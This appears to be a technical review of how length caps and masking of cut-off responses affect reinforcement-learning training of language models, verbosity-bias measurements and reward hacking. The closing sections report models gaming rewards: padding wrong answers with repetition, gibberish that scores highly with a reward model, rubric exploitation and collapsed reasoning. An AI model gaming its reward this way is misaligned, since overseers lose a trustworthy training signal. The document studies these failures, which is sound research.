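In PPO, the value model's prediction replaces the group's average, so cut-off responses can again be masked in two places. The code can leave them out of the model's own update only, or out of the value model's training as well. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) worked out what the second choice optimises.

Write R for the reward and C for the event that a response finishes. For a given prompt, the average reward among finished responses is:

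E[R | C] = (sum over finished responses of probability × reward) / P(C)

Training changes both the numerator and P(C). The quotient rule therefore gives two terms, one for the change in the numerator and one that subtracts the effect of the change in P(C). Together they simplify to:

gradient of E[R | C] = E[(R − E[R | C]) × gradient of log-probability | C]

A value model that sees only finished responses learns to predict E[R | C], the expected reward given that a response finishes. With this prediction as the baseline, the average update under the mask follows the gradient of E[R | C]. Training therefore increases the reward among finished responses, but the objective does not favour finishing more often.

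If the value model also learns from cut-off responses, it predicts the lower figure E[R]. The average advantage of a finished response is then:

E[R | C] − E[R] = truncation rate × (average reward if finished − average reward if cut off)

For the eight-response group this is 3/8 × 0.6 = 0.225 before any normalisation. The incentive to finish grows with the truncation rate and disappears when no responses are cut off. The derivation treats a whole response as one action and assumes an accurate value model. Zhou and colleagues note that the first result may not hold exactly when the value model predicts a value for every token, as it does in practice.

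Their experiments nevertheless matched what the derivation suggests. They trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on programming problems with graded scores and a 32,768-token cap. When they masked both updates, the reward among finished responses rose, but the truncation rate approached 100%, so the overall reward stayed low. The truncation rate also rose in a separate experiment on maths. With no mask, the reward on the programming problems collapsed repeatedly. Masking only the model's own update gave the highest overall reward, although truncation still spiked near step 160.

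This result closely resembles the Skywork result, even though the algorithm, task and cap were different. In both cases, the problem came from removing cut-off responses from the baseline that finished responses are compared with.

### Why the experiments disagree

Liu, Yang and colleagues tested masking at four caps while training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths. Training moved through stages with caps of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. At each stage they ran one version with a mask and one without, both from the same starting point, and evaluated them with a 32K limit. Other experiments used different models, caps and algorithms:

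| Work | Training cap | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 8K | No gain in accuracy at 32K; longer responses |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | 8K | Clear gain |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | 16K | Smaller gain |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | 24K | Almost none |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | 32K | Slight loss |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 8K | Clear gain |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 20K | Little gain |
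| Zhou and colleagues, both updates masked | 32K | Truncation rate near 100% |
| Zhou and colleagues, only the model's own update masked | 32K | Clear gain |

Much of the pattern depends on which responses the cap cuts off. At the start of the 8K stage, about 30% of the responses in the AceReason experiment exceeded the limit, and many of them were presumably sound. As the cap rises, fewer good responses are wrongly penalized for reaching it. The penalty also teaches the model to fit its answer within the cap, and Liu, Yang and colleagues say this is why the unmasked run did better at 32K.

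Liu, Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and searched backwards from the end of each cut-off response for repeated text. With a 20K-token cap, cut-off responses were more often repetitive or unable to stop. With an 8K cap, more of them contained long reasoning that was still making progress. Masking cut-off responses at 8K therefore avoids penalizing reasoning that might have succeeded, while at 20K it mostly exempts repetitive responses that should be penalized.

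They also report that the share of repetitive text among cut-off responses grew during training without a mask, and that masking kept it low. They take this as a sign that masking helps the model learn when to stop. The measure can't establish that, because the share also falls when more non-repetitive responses are cut off. If 10 of 20 cut-off responses are repetitive, the share is 50%. If masking leads another 20 non-repetitive responses to run past the cap, the share falls to 25%, even though the number of repetitive responses hasn't changed.

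The Skywork and AceReason experiments disagree even though both used an 8K cap and 7-billion-parameter models. The Skywork run started with more cut-off responses, so reducing the noise should have helped it more. The difficulty of the training questions may partly explain the disagreement. Liu, Yang and colleagues used fairly simple questions in their 8K stage, most of which the full DeepSeek-R1 model answers in 2K to 4K tokens. If most finished answers are correct, the model has few wrong answers to replace with unfinished ones, so masking can do less harm. The placement of the mask could also matter. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

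Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, had less success with masking, which they tried as one of several ways to encourage longer reasoning. It lengthened responses only a little, and as responses grew, fewer finished within the limit and accuracy fell. In the Countdown experiments in *VL Norm*, responses also grew longer but results did not improve.

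### Does masking help at longer limits?

Masking might still be worthwhile if it preserved long reasoning that improves results once the limit is raised. *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, a model card for an open coding model, gives this as its reason for masking. The card for the larger version, *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, reports 58% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, after training with caps of 16K and then 32K tokens. The score rose to 60.6% with an evaluation cap of 64K, and the card attributes the model's ability to use the extra length to masking.

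Liu, Yang and colleagues tested this idea more directly by evaluating both versions of their final 32K stage at 32K and 64K:

| Benchmark | With mask, 32K | Without mask, 32K | With mask, 64K | Without mask, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

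The masked model gained slightly more from the longer limit than the unmasked model did on three of the four benchmarks, as one would expect if masking leaves responses longer. On AIME 2025, for example, it gained 2.2 points and the unmasked model gained 1.3. But the unmasked model scored higher in all eight comparisons, so the extra length didn't give the masked model an advantage.

The unmasked model's improvement also shows that a higher score at 64K is not by itself evidence that masking helps. DeepCoder's model card compares the trained model with the one it started from, so any difference reflects everything reinforcement learning changed, not just masking. The AceReason comparison isolates masking much better, but most of its differences on maths are small. At 64K tokens, the difference on AIME 2024 is 0.6 points, and each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The difference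 of about 3 points on LiveCodeBench v6 is harder to attribute to noise.

Both versions of the final stage started from a model already trained for three stages with masking. The result therefore supports turning the mask off late in training, when the cap is generous, but it isn't evidence of how a model would do without a mask from the start.

### Masking only some cut-off responses

If some cut-off responses are promising and others are loops, the obvious compromise is to mask only the promising ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tried this with coding models. Their method sets a response's advantage to zero only if it meets four conditions:

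- It has reached the cap.
- It is correct or incomplete, rather than wrong.
- Its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them.
- A random draw selects it, with a chosen probability.

A looping response keeps its penalty, and so does a response that gives a wrong solution before it reaches the cap. Because the draw is random, even promising responses sometimes receive a penalty, which preserves some pressure to finish. The code applies the mask after computing the group's average.

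If the code applies the repetition test literally, it would catch only loops whose length divides evenly into 128 tokens. When a model repeats a 64-token passage, the last two blocks of 128 tokens are identical and the test catches the loop. When it repeats a 50-token passage, the two blocks start at different points in the passage, so they don't match and the test misses the loop.

Li and colleagues compared masking rates on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Masking every cut-off response made performance rise quickly and then fall sharply. At lower rates, performance improved more slowly but peaked higher. With more masking, responses also grew faster and settled closer to the cap. At a rate of 30%, they already grew about as fast as with full masking. The conditional mask ended with better performance than either full masking or none.

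They also trained models with a cap of 4K tokens and tested them at 4K and 8K. These are the scores on LiveCodeBench:

| Model and method | Tested at 4K | Tested at 8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| 1.7B, DAPO-style baseline | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 1.7B, full recipe with conditional mask | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| 4B, GRPO | 35.6 | 36.3 |
| 4B, DAPO-style baseline | 35.9 | 36.3 |
| 4B, full recipe with conditional mask | 37.7 | 38.7 |

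The longer limit helped the smaller model only when it had trained with the new recipe, and then by only 0.7 points. Most of the recipe's advantage was already present at 4K. The recipe also includes a new way of choosing the sampling temperature, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the mask. The comparison of masking rates is better evidence for conditional masking. Like the other experiments, it indicates that masking every cut-off response is risky when many responses reach the cap.

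### When the mask discards most of the batch

A mask can also stop learning altogether. Verma, who worked with one or a few GPUs, turned on mask_truncated_completions because guides recommended it. A large fraction of the responses were legitimately long and regularly reached the cap, so the mask discarded most of the batch and the reward went flat. The loss curve didn't reveal the cause because the discarded responses were left out of the update.

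Verma's explanation is that too few responses survived in each group to differ from one another. A calculation shows how quickly this can happen with a mask before averaging. Suppose groups have 8 responses and half of the finished ones are correct. A group is useful only if it contains at least one correct and one wrong finished response:

P(useful group) = 1 − 2 × (1 − f/2)^8 + (1 − f)^8

Here f is the share of responses that finish, and each response is treated as independent. If all responses finish, 99% of groups are useful. At a truncation rate of 30%, 94% are still useful, so masking loses few useful groups. At a truncation rate of 80%, the share drops to 31%.

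If the cut-off responses stayed in the average with a reward of 0, 57% of the groups would be useful at that truncation rate, because a single correct response among seven cut-off ones would still get a positive advantage. The figure is the same whether the code masks the cut-off responses after averaging or not at all, so a run with a high truncation rate loses many more groups if it masks them before averaging. Real prompts vary in difficulty, and the hardest ones, which tend to need the longest responses, would lose their learning signal sooner than these averages suggest.

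To fix this, Verma raised the cap so that the long responses could finish. On a small GPU, a higher cap may require fewer responses per batch or a smaller model. In this run, masking cut-off responses removed the responses the model needed to learn from, although it had seemed to require fewer resources than raising the cap.

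## How a cap distorts measurements of length and verbosity bias

When a 256-token cap stops a response, the training log records a length of 256, whether the response would have ended at 260 tokens or at 3,000. Statisticians call this censoring, which means the researcher knows only that the value is at least some limit. Patients' survival times are censored in the same way if a medical trial ends while they are still alive.

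A cap makes the measured average length too low because responses that hit it are cut off, and the error grows as responses get longer. Training can therefore double the length that responses would reach without a cap while the measured average barely changes.

### What a 256-token cap does to an average

Suppose a model has the same chance of ending its response after every token. Its response lengths then follow an exponential distribution, in which short responses are common and a few are very long. With a true mean of μ tokens and a cap of c tokens:

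share of responses cut off = e^(−c/μ)

measured mean = μ × (1 − e^(−c/μ))

A cap of 256 tokens gives these results:

| True mean | Share cut off | Measured mean, all responses | Measured mean, finished responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 28% | 144 | 101 |
| 400 | 53% | 189 | 114 |
| 800 | 73% | 219 | 121 |

If training doubles the true mean from 200 to 400 tokens, the measured mean rises by only 31%. The next doubling, to 800, raises it by 16%. On a training curve, growth appears to level off even though the true mean keeps doubling.

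Averaging only the responses that finish within the cap underestimates the true mean length even more, because it excludes the longest responses. In the example, this average rises by 20% while the true mean quadruples, and if lengths are exponentially distributed, it can never exceed half the cap. TRL logs the average length both with and without the cut-off responses, and both are far too low when the truncation rate is high.

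A cap distorts the median less than the mean because the median doesn't depend on how long the longest responses are. When the true mean is 200 tokens, the median is 139 with or without the cap. But once the cap cuts off more than half of the responses, the median equals the cap.

### Recovering the true mean, and when this fails

In this example, a simple correction gives the right answer:

estimated mean = total tokens generated / number of finished responses

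If the true mean length is 400 tokens, a thousand capped responses contain about 189,000 tokens, and about 473 of the responses finish before the cap. Dividing the number of tokens by the number of finished responses gives about 400, the true mean. The model could have ended its response at any of those tokens, so the number of endings divided by the number of tokens estimates the chance of ending at each one, and the mean length is the inverse of that chance.

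The correction fails if the chance of ending changes as the response goes on. Suppose 90% of responses have a true mean length of 200 tokens, but the other 10% fall into a loop and never end. The corrected estimate is 239 tokens with a cap of 256, 655 with a cap of 4,096, and 3,841 with a cap of 32,768. It depends mostly on the cap because the looping responses have no true length.

The error can also go the other way. If lengths are spread evenly between 100 and 400 tokens, the true mean is 250. With a cap of 256, the correction gives 414, because it assumes that responses still running at 256 tokens will continue for another 414 on average, but they all end within 144. The uncorrected mean of 215 is closer to the truth. Real responses probably include both patterns, since models tend to stop once they have answered the question but sometimes fail to stop at all, so the corrected figure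 is only a rough guide.

### A weaker correlation between length and reward

Researchers often measure verbosity bias as the correlation between length and reward, and a cap can shrink this correlation too. Suppose each token adds 0.01 to a reward model's score, and everything else about a response adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 4 points. If lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 400 tokens, their standard deviation is also 400 tokens, so length adds variation with a standard deviation of 4 points as well. Without a cap, the correlation between length and reward is then 0.71.

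With a cap of 256 tokens, the standard deviation of the lengths falls to 87 tokens, which corresponds to 0.87 points of reward. If the other variation in reward stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.21. The reward model is as biased as before, but the correlation is weaker because the responses differ less in length. If every response reached the cap, their lengths would all be equal and the correlation would be undefined.

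The correlation between length and reward also depends on how the code scores cut-off responses. If they get a fixed penalty, the longest responses in the log have some of the lowest rewards, and the correlation could turn negative. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has no length bias, unless few responses were cut off.

### The 2023 experiments on length and reward

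Singhal and colleagues measured verbosity bias in detail and under tight caps, so their results show how much a cap can affect such measurements in practice. In 2023, researchers knew that responses tend to get longer during RLHF, but they largely dismissed this as an artefact of PPO. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters, and saved memory by updating only a small set of added weights. Their three datasets were WebGPT (general questions), RLCD (conversation) and Stack (technical questions).

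| Dataset | Training cap | Test cap | Average length before PPO | Average length after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 156 | 256 | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| RLCD | 156 | 256 | 59 | 94 | 27% |
| Stack | 256 | 256 | 203 | 257 | 53% |

On Stack, the average length after training is within a token of the cap, and the difference probably comes from how Singhal and colleagues counted. Practically every response must therefore have reached the limit. They note that their Stack models tended to produce "unboundedly long outputs" after PPO, and two of the three trained answers they print break off mid-sentence. The figure of 257 therefore measures the cap and puts no upper limit on how long the answers would have become without it.

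The WebGPT figure is also too low, though we can't tell by how much. Responses averaged 230 tokens, only 26 below the limit of 256. At least half of them must have been longer than 204 tokens, and many may therefore have hit the limit.

PPO also never rewarded a 230-token answer, because the training cap was 156 tokens. The paper doesn't say what that cap counts, but if it included the prompt, the training responses were even shorter. If the code scored cut-off responses as if they were complete, training gave the model no incentive to finish by token 156, and it may have kept generating past that point in testing. Two of the trained WebGPT answers in the paper end properly, so the model could still stop, but part of the 130-token increase may reflect a weaker tendency to stop rather than a learned preference for answers of that length.

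### How much of the reward came from length

To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they compared the average reward before and after PPO. They called the weighted average of these differences the non-length reward gain:

non-length gain = sum over buckets of (share of responses in the bucket × change in average reward within it)

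On WebGPT, the total reward rose by 0.82, but the average reward within length buckets rose by only 0.02, so almost all of the gain came from answers moving into longer buckets. The within-bucket gain was 0.25 out of 0.94 on RLCD and 0.48 out of 0.89 on Stack.

The non-length share of the reward gain depends on how much room the responses had to grow, so it does not establish that the Stack reward model was the least biased of the three. Suppose each extra token adds 0.01 points and training also adds 0.4 points unrelated to length. With the same reward model and the same 0.4-point improvement, the non-length share is 0.4 / 1.4 = 29% if responses grow by 100 tokens, and 0.4 / 0.5 = 80% if the cap limits growth to 10 tokens.

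Singhal and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the high non-length share on Stack, where responses were already close to the limit before training. They add that technical answers may also depend more on features other than length. Their numbers allow a rough estimate of the limit's effect. On Stack, length accounted for 0.41 points over 54 extra tokens, or about 0.0076 points per token. At that rate, the non-length share would have been about 33% if responses had grown by 130 tokens, as on WebGPT, and about 19% if they had grown by the same factor as on WebGPT. The second estimate is below the figure for RLCD, so the data don't establish whether Stack or RLCD had the more length-dependent reward.

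The correlations between length and reward have the same weakness. The correlation was lowest on Stack, at 0.55, compared with 0.67 on RLCD and 0.72 on WebGPT. The starting model's answers were also closest to the limit on Stack, so their lengths had the least room to vary upwards.

The 2% figure for WebGPT is fragile for a different reason. PPO had lengthened the responses so much that few buckets contained responses from both before and after training, which the comparison requires. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. Responses then averaged 120 tokens, well below both caps, and the non-length share of the reward gain was 15%. This estimate is probably more reliable, though length still accounts for 85% of the gain under it.

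### Training on length alone

The experiment with the length-only reward is less vulnerable to the cap. Its formula was:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target length L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. They also tried two other versions: one without the drift penalty, and one with no training at all, which sampled 8 responses from the starting model and kept the longest. The table shows how often the judges preferred each version to the starting model, with its average length in tokens:

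| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Length-only reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of 8 responses, no training | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

On WebGPT, the 2-point difference between the learned and length-only rewards could easily be due to chance, because a win rate from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2 points. Neither cap can explain the length-only result, because the responses averaged 118 tokens, well below both.

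Extra length alone can't explain it either. The longest-of-8 responses were longer, at 141 tokens, but won no more often than the starting model. Singhal and colleagues suggest the drift penalty is responsible. It discourages repetitive text, so a model that has to write more may learn to write more descriptively.

On Stack, by contrast, all four methods produced responses of 248 to 257 tokens and won 57–59% of comparisons. The responses had all run into roughly the same limit, so the experiment could hardly have shown a difference in length. The methods might be equivalent on technical questions, but this dataset alone is weak evidence that picking the longest sample works as well as PPO.

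### Attempts to keep responses short

Singhal and colleagues also tried to stop the growth in length directly. One method replaced responses above a length threshold with other responses chosen at random from the same batch. The threshold was 124 tokens on WebGPT, 74 on RLCD and 224 on Stack. Another method subtracted a penalty from the reward that grew with length. Replacing long responses worked only on WebGPT, and the penalty worked only on RLCD. In the other four cases the reward did not increase during training, and stricter versions generally made this worse.

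They interpret these failures as further evidence that PPO depends on length. This makes sense for WebGPT, where almost all of the reward gain came from longer responses, so a penalty that cancelled that gain would leave little to learn. The interpretation fits Stack less well, because if half of the gain there really had nothing to do with length, a model that couldn't write longer answers should still have improved.

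The cap may have inflated the non-length share on Stack, as the calculation above suggests, but the method itself may also have been at fault. The starting model's Stack answers averaged 203 tokens, so a threshold of 224 could have removed a large part of every batch. The replacements would then have been copies of the remaining short responses, leaving fewer distinct examples to learn from, much as a mask that discards most of the batch would. We can't tell from a failed run of this kind why the intervention broke the training.

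The cap also makes it hard to rank the methods that did work. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average length from 230 to 128 tokens, and judges liked the answers about as much as those from ordinary PPO. On Stack, the same method cut it only from 257 to 249. The cap may have hidden a larger reduction on Stack, so these figures don't establish that rescaling works less well on technical questions than on general ones. If, without the cap, ordinary PPO would have produced 500-token answers on Stack and rescaling 260-token ones, the measured averages would have been almost as close together.

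Only a large reduction in length is visible under these conditions, and one method achieved it. Singhal and colleagues balanced the reward model's training data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, this cut the average to 148 tokens, below the starting model's 203, and judges preferred the result to ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely better than chance at predicting preferences, and on RLCD the correlation with length stayed at 0.62.

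### Runs with more room

Three projects from 2026 used GRPO with much higher caps. One trained against a learned reward model, as in the 2023 work. The other two used rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each prompt. A second language model, called the verifier, checks whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward combines the results.

| Run | Training cap (tokens) | Average length before | Average length after | Share cut off after training |
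|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 1,171 | 2,343 | At most 29% in tests |
| Reward model, Qwen3-4B | 4,096 | 1,139 | 2,374 | At most 29% in tests |
| Medical rubrics, Qwen2.5-7B | 2,000 | About 520 | About 1,440 | At most about 72% |
| Finance rubrics, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | About 2,400 | About 4,900 | 35–96% |
| Legal rubrics, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | About 1,900 | About 4,900 | 35–96% |

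The "at most" figures are calculated from the average lengths. Each cut-off response is as long as the cap, so the share of cut-off responses can't exceed the average length divided by the cap. The true shares may be far lower.

The reward-model runs come from Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained the versions of Qwen3 that answer without a separate reasoning stage, and tested them with a cap of 8,192 tokens, twice the training cap. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, responses roughly doubled in length. The higher test cap makes this a much better measurement than the one on Stack, because only about 3% of responses would reach 8,192 tokens if the lengths were exponentially distributed with a mean of 2,343.

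Their scores also show why length correction matters. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 66.6 to 85.8 on Arena-Hard, where Li, Lou and colleagues did not correct for length. Its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval fell from 40.1 to 33.9 as its responses grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. The larger model improved on both benchmarks, so not all of its extra length was padding.

The increase in length was not necessary for a high score either. Li, Lou and colleagues also multiplied each reward by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer relative to its group. The larger model then scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with an average of 1,178 tokens, while ordinary GRPO scored 90.6 with twice as many tokens. They attribute the longer responses under ordinary GRPO to the reward model's bias toward long answers, though the way the loss averages over tokens can also change the length.

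*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the medical run, in which responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The token figures in the table assume about 4 characters per token. The rubrics help explain the growth, because about 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list or a safety disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. When responses to the same prompt got longer during training, they tended to meet more of the criteria about presence (a correlation of 0.53), but the correlation was practically zero for the criteria about errors and unwanted content.

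The longer responses did contain more of what the rubrics asked for, so this differs from a bias towards padding. But judges without a rubric preferred the starting model's answers on 78% of prompts. They rated the trained model higher only for completeness, and its conciseness score fell from 5.7 to 2.8 out of 7. Some responses may have lost marks because the cap cut them off, but that would hardly explain why judges found them too long.

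Mahmoud and colleagues also compared two verifiers. In the medical domain, responses grew 2.8-fold with the stronger one and 4.1-fold with the weaker one. A 4.1-fold increase from the same starting length would bring responses to about 8,550 characters, or roughly 2,140 tokens, slightly over the 2,000-token cap. The conversion is rough, but if the tests used the same cap, responses in the weak-verifier run must have been close to it, and the comparison understates how much more the weaker verifier encouraged length.

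In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with a range of verifiers to test whether inexpensive ones suffice. The cap clearly affected their finance and legal runs. With every verifier used in those runs, responses grew to an average of about 4,900 tokens, just below the cap of 5,000. Truncation rates at the end of training ranged from 35% to 96%. In the finance run with GPT oss 120B as the verifier, the rate rose from 9% to 96%.

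An average of 4,900 tokens gives almost no information about how long these responses would have been without the cap. Dividing the total tokens by the number of finished responses gives an estimate of about 7,500 tokens at a truncation rate of 35% and about 120,000 at 96%. Neither estimate is credible, because this method assumes the model is equally likely to end at every token, which is clearly false. But runs with such different truncation rates may well have had very different true lengths, even though their measured averages were nearly the same.

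Rubrics can make responses more likely to reach the cap. Unlike a maths checker, a rubric can credit every criterion a response meets before the cutoff, so an unfinished response may lose little reward. Plesner and colleagues also used no effective drift penalty, which removed another restraint on length.

### Which findings about verbosity hold

The best-supported finding is that responses get longer during RLHF. They grew under caps of 156 and 256 tokens in 2023 and under caps of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens in 2026, with different models, rewards and algorithms. Censoring can't easily create this pattern, because it usually makes growth look smaller than it is. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which used a cap of 512 tokens in its PPO experiments, also reports a strong correlation between reward and length across 4,000 outputs of its starting model.

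An additional experiment by Singhal and colleagues suggests that caps don't fully explain the growth in length, although giving full reward to unfinished text does remove the incentive to stop. They trained models with direct preference optimization, which learns from existing pairs of answers and generates no responses during training, so a generation cap couldn't have affected what the models learned. Average length still rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 59 to 68 on RLCD and from 203 to 248 on Stack.

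Even so, whether responses grow or shrink depends on what the reward measures. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO did not make responses longer. A short refusal is often the safest answer. A very poor verifier can also make responses much shorter. In one run by Plesner and colleagues, the smallest model's responses shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

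In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five newer reward models on school maths problems. They had a language model rewrite correct answers to be more verbose, which raised the average length from 171 words to 477 without changing the result. They then measured how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one of ordinary length. An unbiased model would prefer the correct answer equally often in either version.

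All five models were biased, but not in the same direction. An older model based on DeBERTa did much better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer ones did worse, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect.

One of the five reward models was the Skywork model that Li, Lou and colleagues used when response lengths doubled. The two results are compatible because a reward model can penalise padding in a maths solution, which adds nothing new, and still reward a longer chat answer, which may cover more of the question. A single test of length bias therefore doesn't predict whether responses will grow in training.

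The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter chat model had been tested with a cap of 256 tokens instead of 8,192. If its response lengths were exponentially distributed, the increase in mean length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens would have appeared as an increase from 230 to 243, or about 5%. If hardly any of its answers were shorter than 256 tokens, there would have been no visible change. Singhal and colleagues report an increase of 54 tokens on Stack, but the true increase could be several times as large.

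Rankings are the least reliable results, because a cap can affect the compared runs to different degrees. In the finance experiments, GPT oss 120B agreed with the strongest judges on 90% of the criteria, more than most of the other verifiers. But the model trained with it scored only 0.38, while six of the other seven verifiers led to scores of 0.45 or 0.46. The cap may have affected this run more than the others, so the low score doesn't establish that agreement with strong judges is a poor guide to choosing a training verifier, or that GPT oss 120B has a hidden flaw.

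But 96% of responses in this run were cut off, so the low finance score may come from answers that never reached their conclusions. On the medical tasks, which used the same cap, the model trained with GPT oss 120B scored 0.43, in line with most of the others. Plesner and colleagues warn that the cap may interact differently with each verifier and that the final scores should be read with this in mind. Only a comparison at a higher cap could show whether GPT oss 120B is a worse verifier for finance or just encourages longer answers.

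## How a cap hides, creates or redirects reward hacking

A cap can change which reward hacks a run produces, as well as the response lengths measured. It can hide a hack that needs more tokens than the cap allows. It can create one if the model gets more reward by finishing early than by doing the task properly. It can also redirect optimisation from length to some other trait that increases reward. Researchers have observed all of these hacks directly, but they have mostly inferred the cap's role in hiding or causing them.

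### Hacks that need room

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems. The model had first learned to imitate long solutions from a stronger reasoning model. When the reward was simply 1 for a correct answer, responses grew until many of them no longer fitted in the 16K context window, and training accuracy fell. To stabilise the length, Yeo and colleagues designed a reward that depends on both correctness and length:

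reward = r_L + ½ × (r_0 − r_L) × (1 + cos(π × length / cap))

Here r_0 is the reward at length zero and r_L is the reward at the cap. For correct answers, r_0 was 2 and r_L was 1, so shorter solutions earned slightly more. For wrong answers, r_0 was −10 and r_L was 0, so longer attempts lost less. This was meant to encourage the model to think for longer about problems it could not yet solve. A response that reached the cap of 14,336 tokens got −10. The formula gives these rewards:

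| Response length (tokens) | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.95 | −9.50 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 12,288 | 1.05 | −0.50 |
| 14,336 (cut off) | −10 | −10 |

Padding a wrong answer from 2,048 to 12,288 tokens raises its reward by 9 points, while padding a correct one lowers it by only 0.9. If padding doesn't change the answer or push the response past the cap, it raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 10/11 (about 91%), which is nearly always the case on hard problems.

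With enough training, the model began to exploit this by repeating itself to lengthen its responses to hard questions, without learning to solve them. Yeo and colleagues used the frequency of the word "alternatively" as a rough measure of how often the model tried a new approach, and that frequency fell. Together with the repetition, this suggests that the extra tokens were not extra reasoning. The hacking was worse when training accuracy was low, as expected from the calculation above.

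They countered it with a repetition penalty. The code finds any sequence of 40 tokens that already occurred in the response and gives each token in the repeat a reward of −0.05. Penalizing the repeated tokens worked better than making one deduction for the whole response, presumably because the model could then learn where the repetition happened. The code also discounts the penalty with distance, so each token is penalized mainly for repetition that soon follows it. With their discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 100 tokens later counts for about 37% of its full value. The model trained with the penalty wrote shorter responses and scored better on the benchmarks.

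A lower cap would have made the hack harder to recognise but would not have removed the incentive for it. This is an inference, because Yeo and colleagues trained with caps of 2,048 and 6,144 tokens only with the repetition penalty switched on. The reward depends on length relative to the cap, so at a cap of 2,048 the model could gain the same 9 points by padding a wrong answer from about 290 tokens to about 1,760. But a 500-token passage fits into 2,048 tokens only 4 times, compared with 28 times in 14,336, and a few repeated passages could pass for a model checking its work.

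The amount of training also matters, because the repetition appeared only after a long run. Low-budget runs usually have low caps and also stop early, and a short run could miss this hack at any cap.

Learned reward models can have much sharper length thresholds. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, studied a Skywork reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They took nonsense responses that it scored very highly, shortened them in steps of 256 tokens and scored each version. The shortest versions averaged below zero. At 1,792 tokens the average was about +7, compared with the +17.5 that GPT-5's answers received. At the full 2,048 tokens, the average jumped to more than +30.

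Anyone who had scored only the first 1,792 tokens would have concluded that the reward model scored sensible answers higher than this nonsense. The failure depended on the kind of nonsense as well as its length, since random tokens of the full length averaged −3.4.

This is direct evidence about the scores but only indirect evidence about training, because the responses came from optimisation with a 2,048-token cap and Zhang and colleagues shortened them afterwards. A run capped at 1,792 tokens might have produced different nonsense that scored highly at that length. The last 256 tokens may also have mattered because of their content rather than the length they added. Removing 256 tokens from the beginning instead would help distinguish these explanations. The length test covered only one reward model in one set-up, so it does not establish 2,048 tokens as a general threshold.

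### Pressure to skip the reasoning

A cap makes it risky to reason at length before answering. Suppose that wrong answers and cut-off responses both get zero reward. If the model answers at once, it is right with probability g. If it reasons first, it finishes within the cap with probability f and is then right with probability p. Answering at once earns more when:

g > f × p

A blind guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Even if reasoning raises accuracy to 90%, guessing earns more reward on average when fewer than about 56% of the reasoned responses finish. On a maths problem whose answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guess is almost never right, so reasoning is better even if most responses are cut off. A cap should therefore produce bare answers mainly in tasks with few possible answers.

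Reasoning collapsed in two experiments that used tasks of this kind. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta used GRPO to train models to decide whether content violated a policy. When the reward depended on matching the correct label, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The model often gave a brief or empty explanation followed by "true" or "false".

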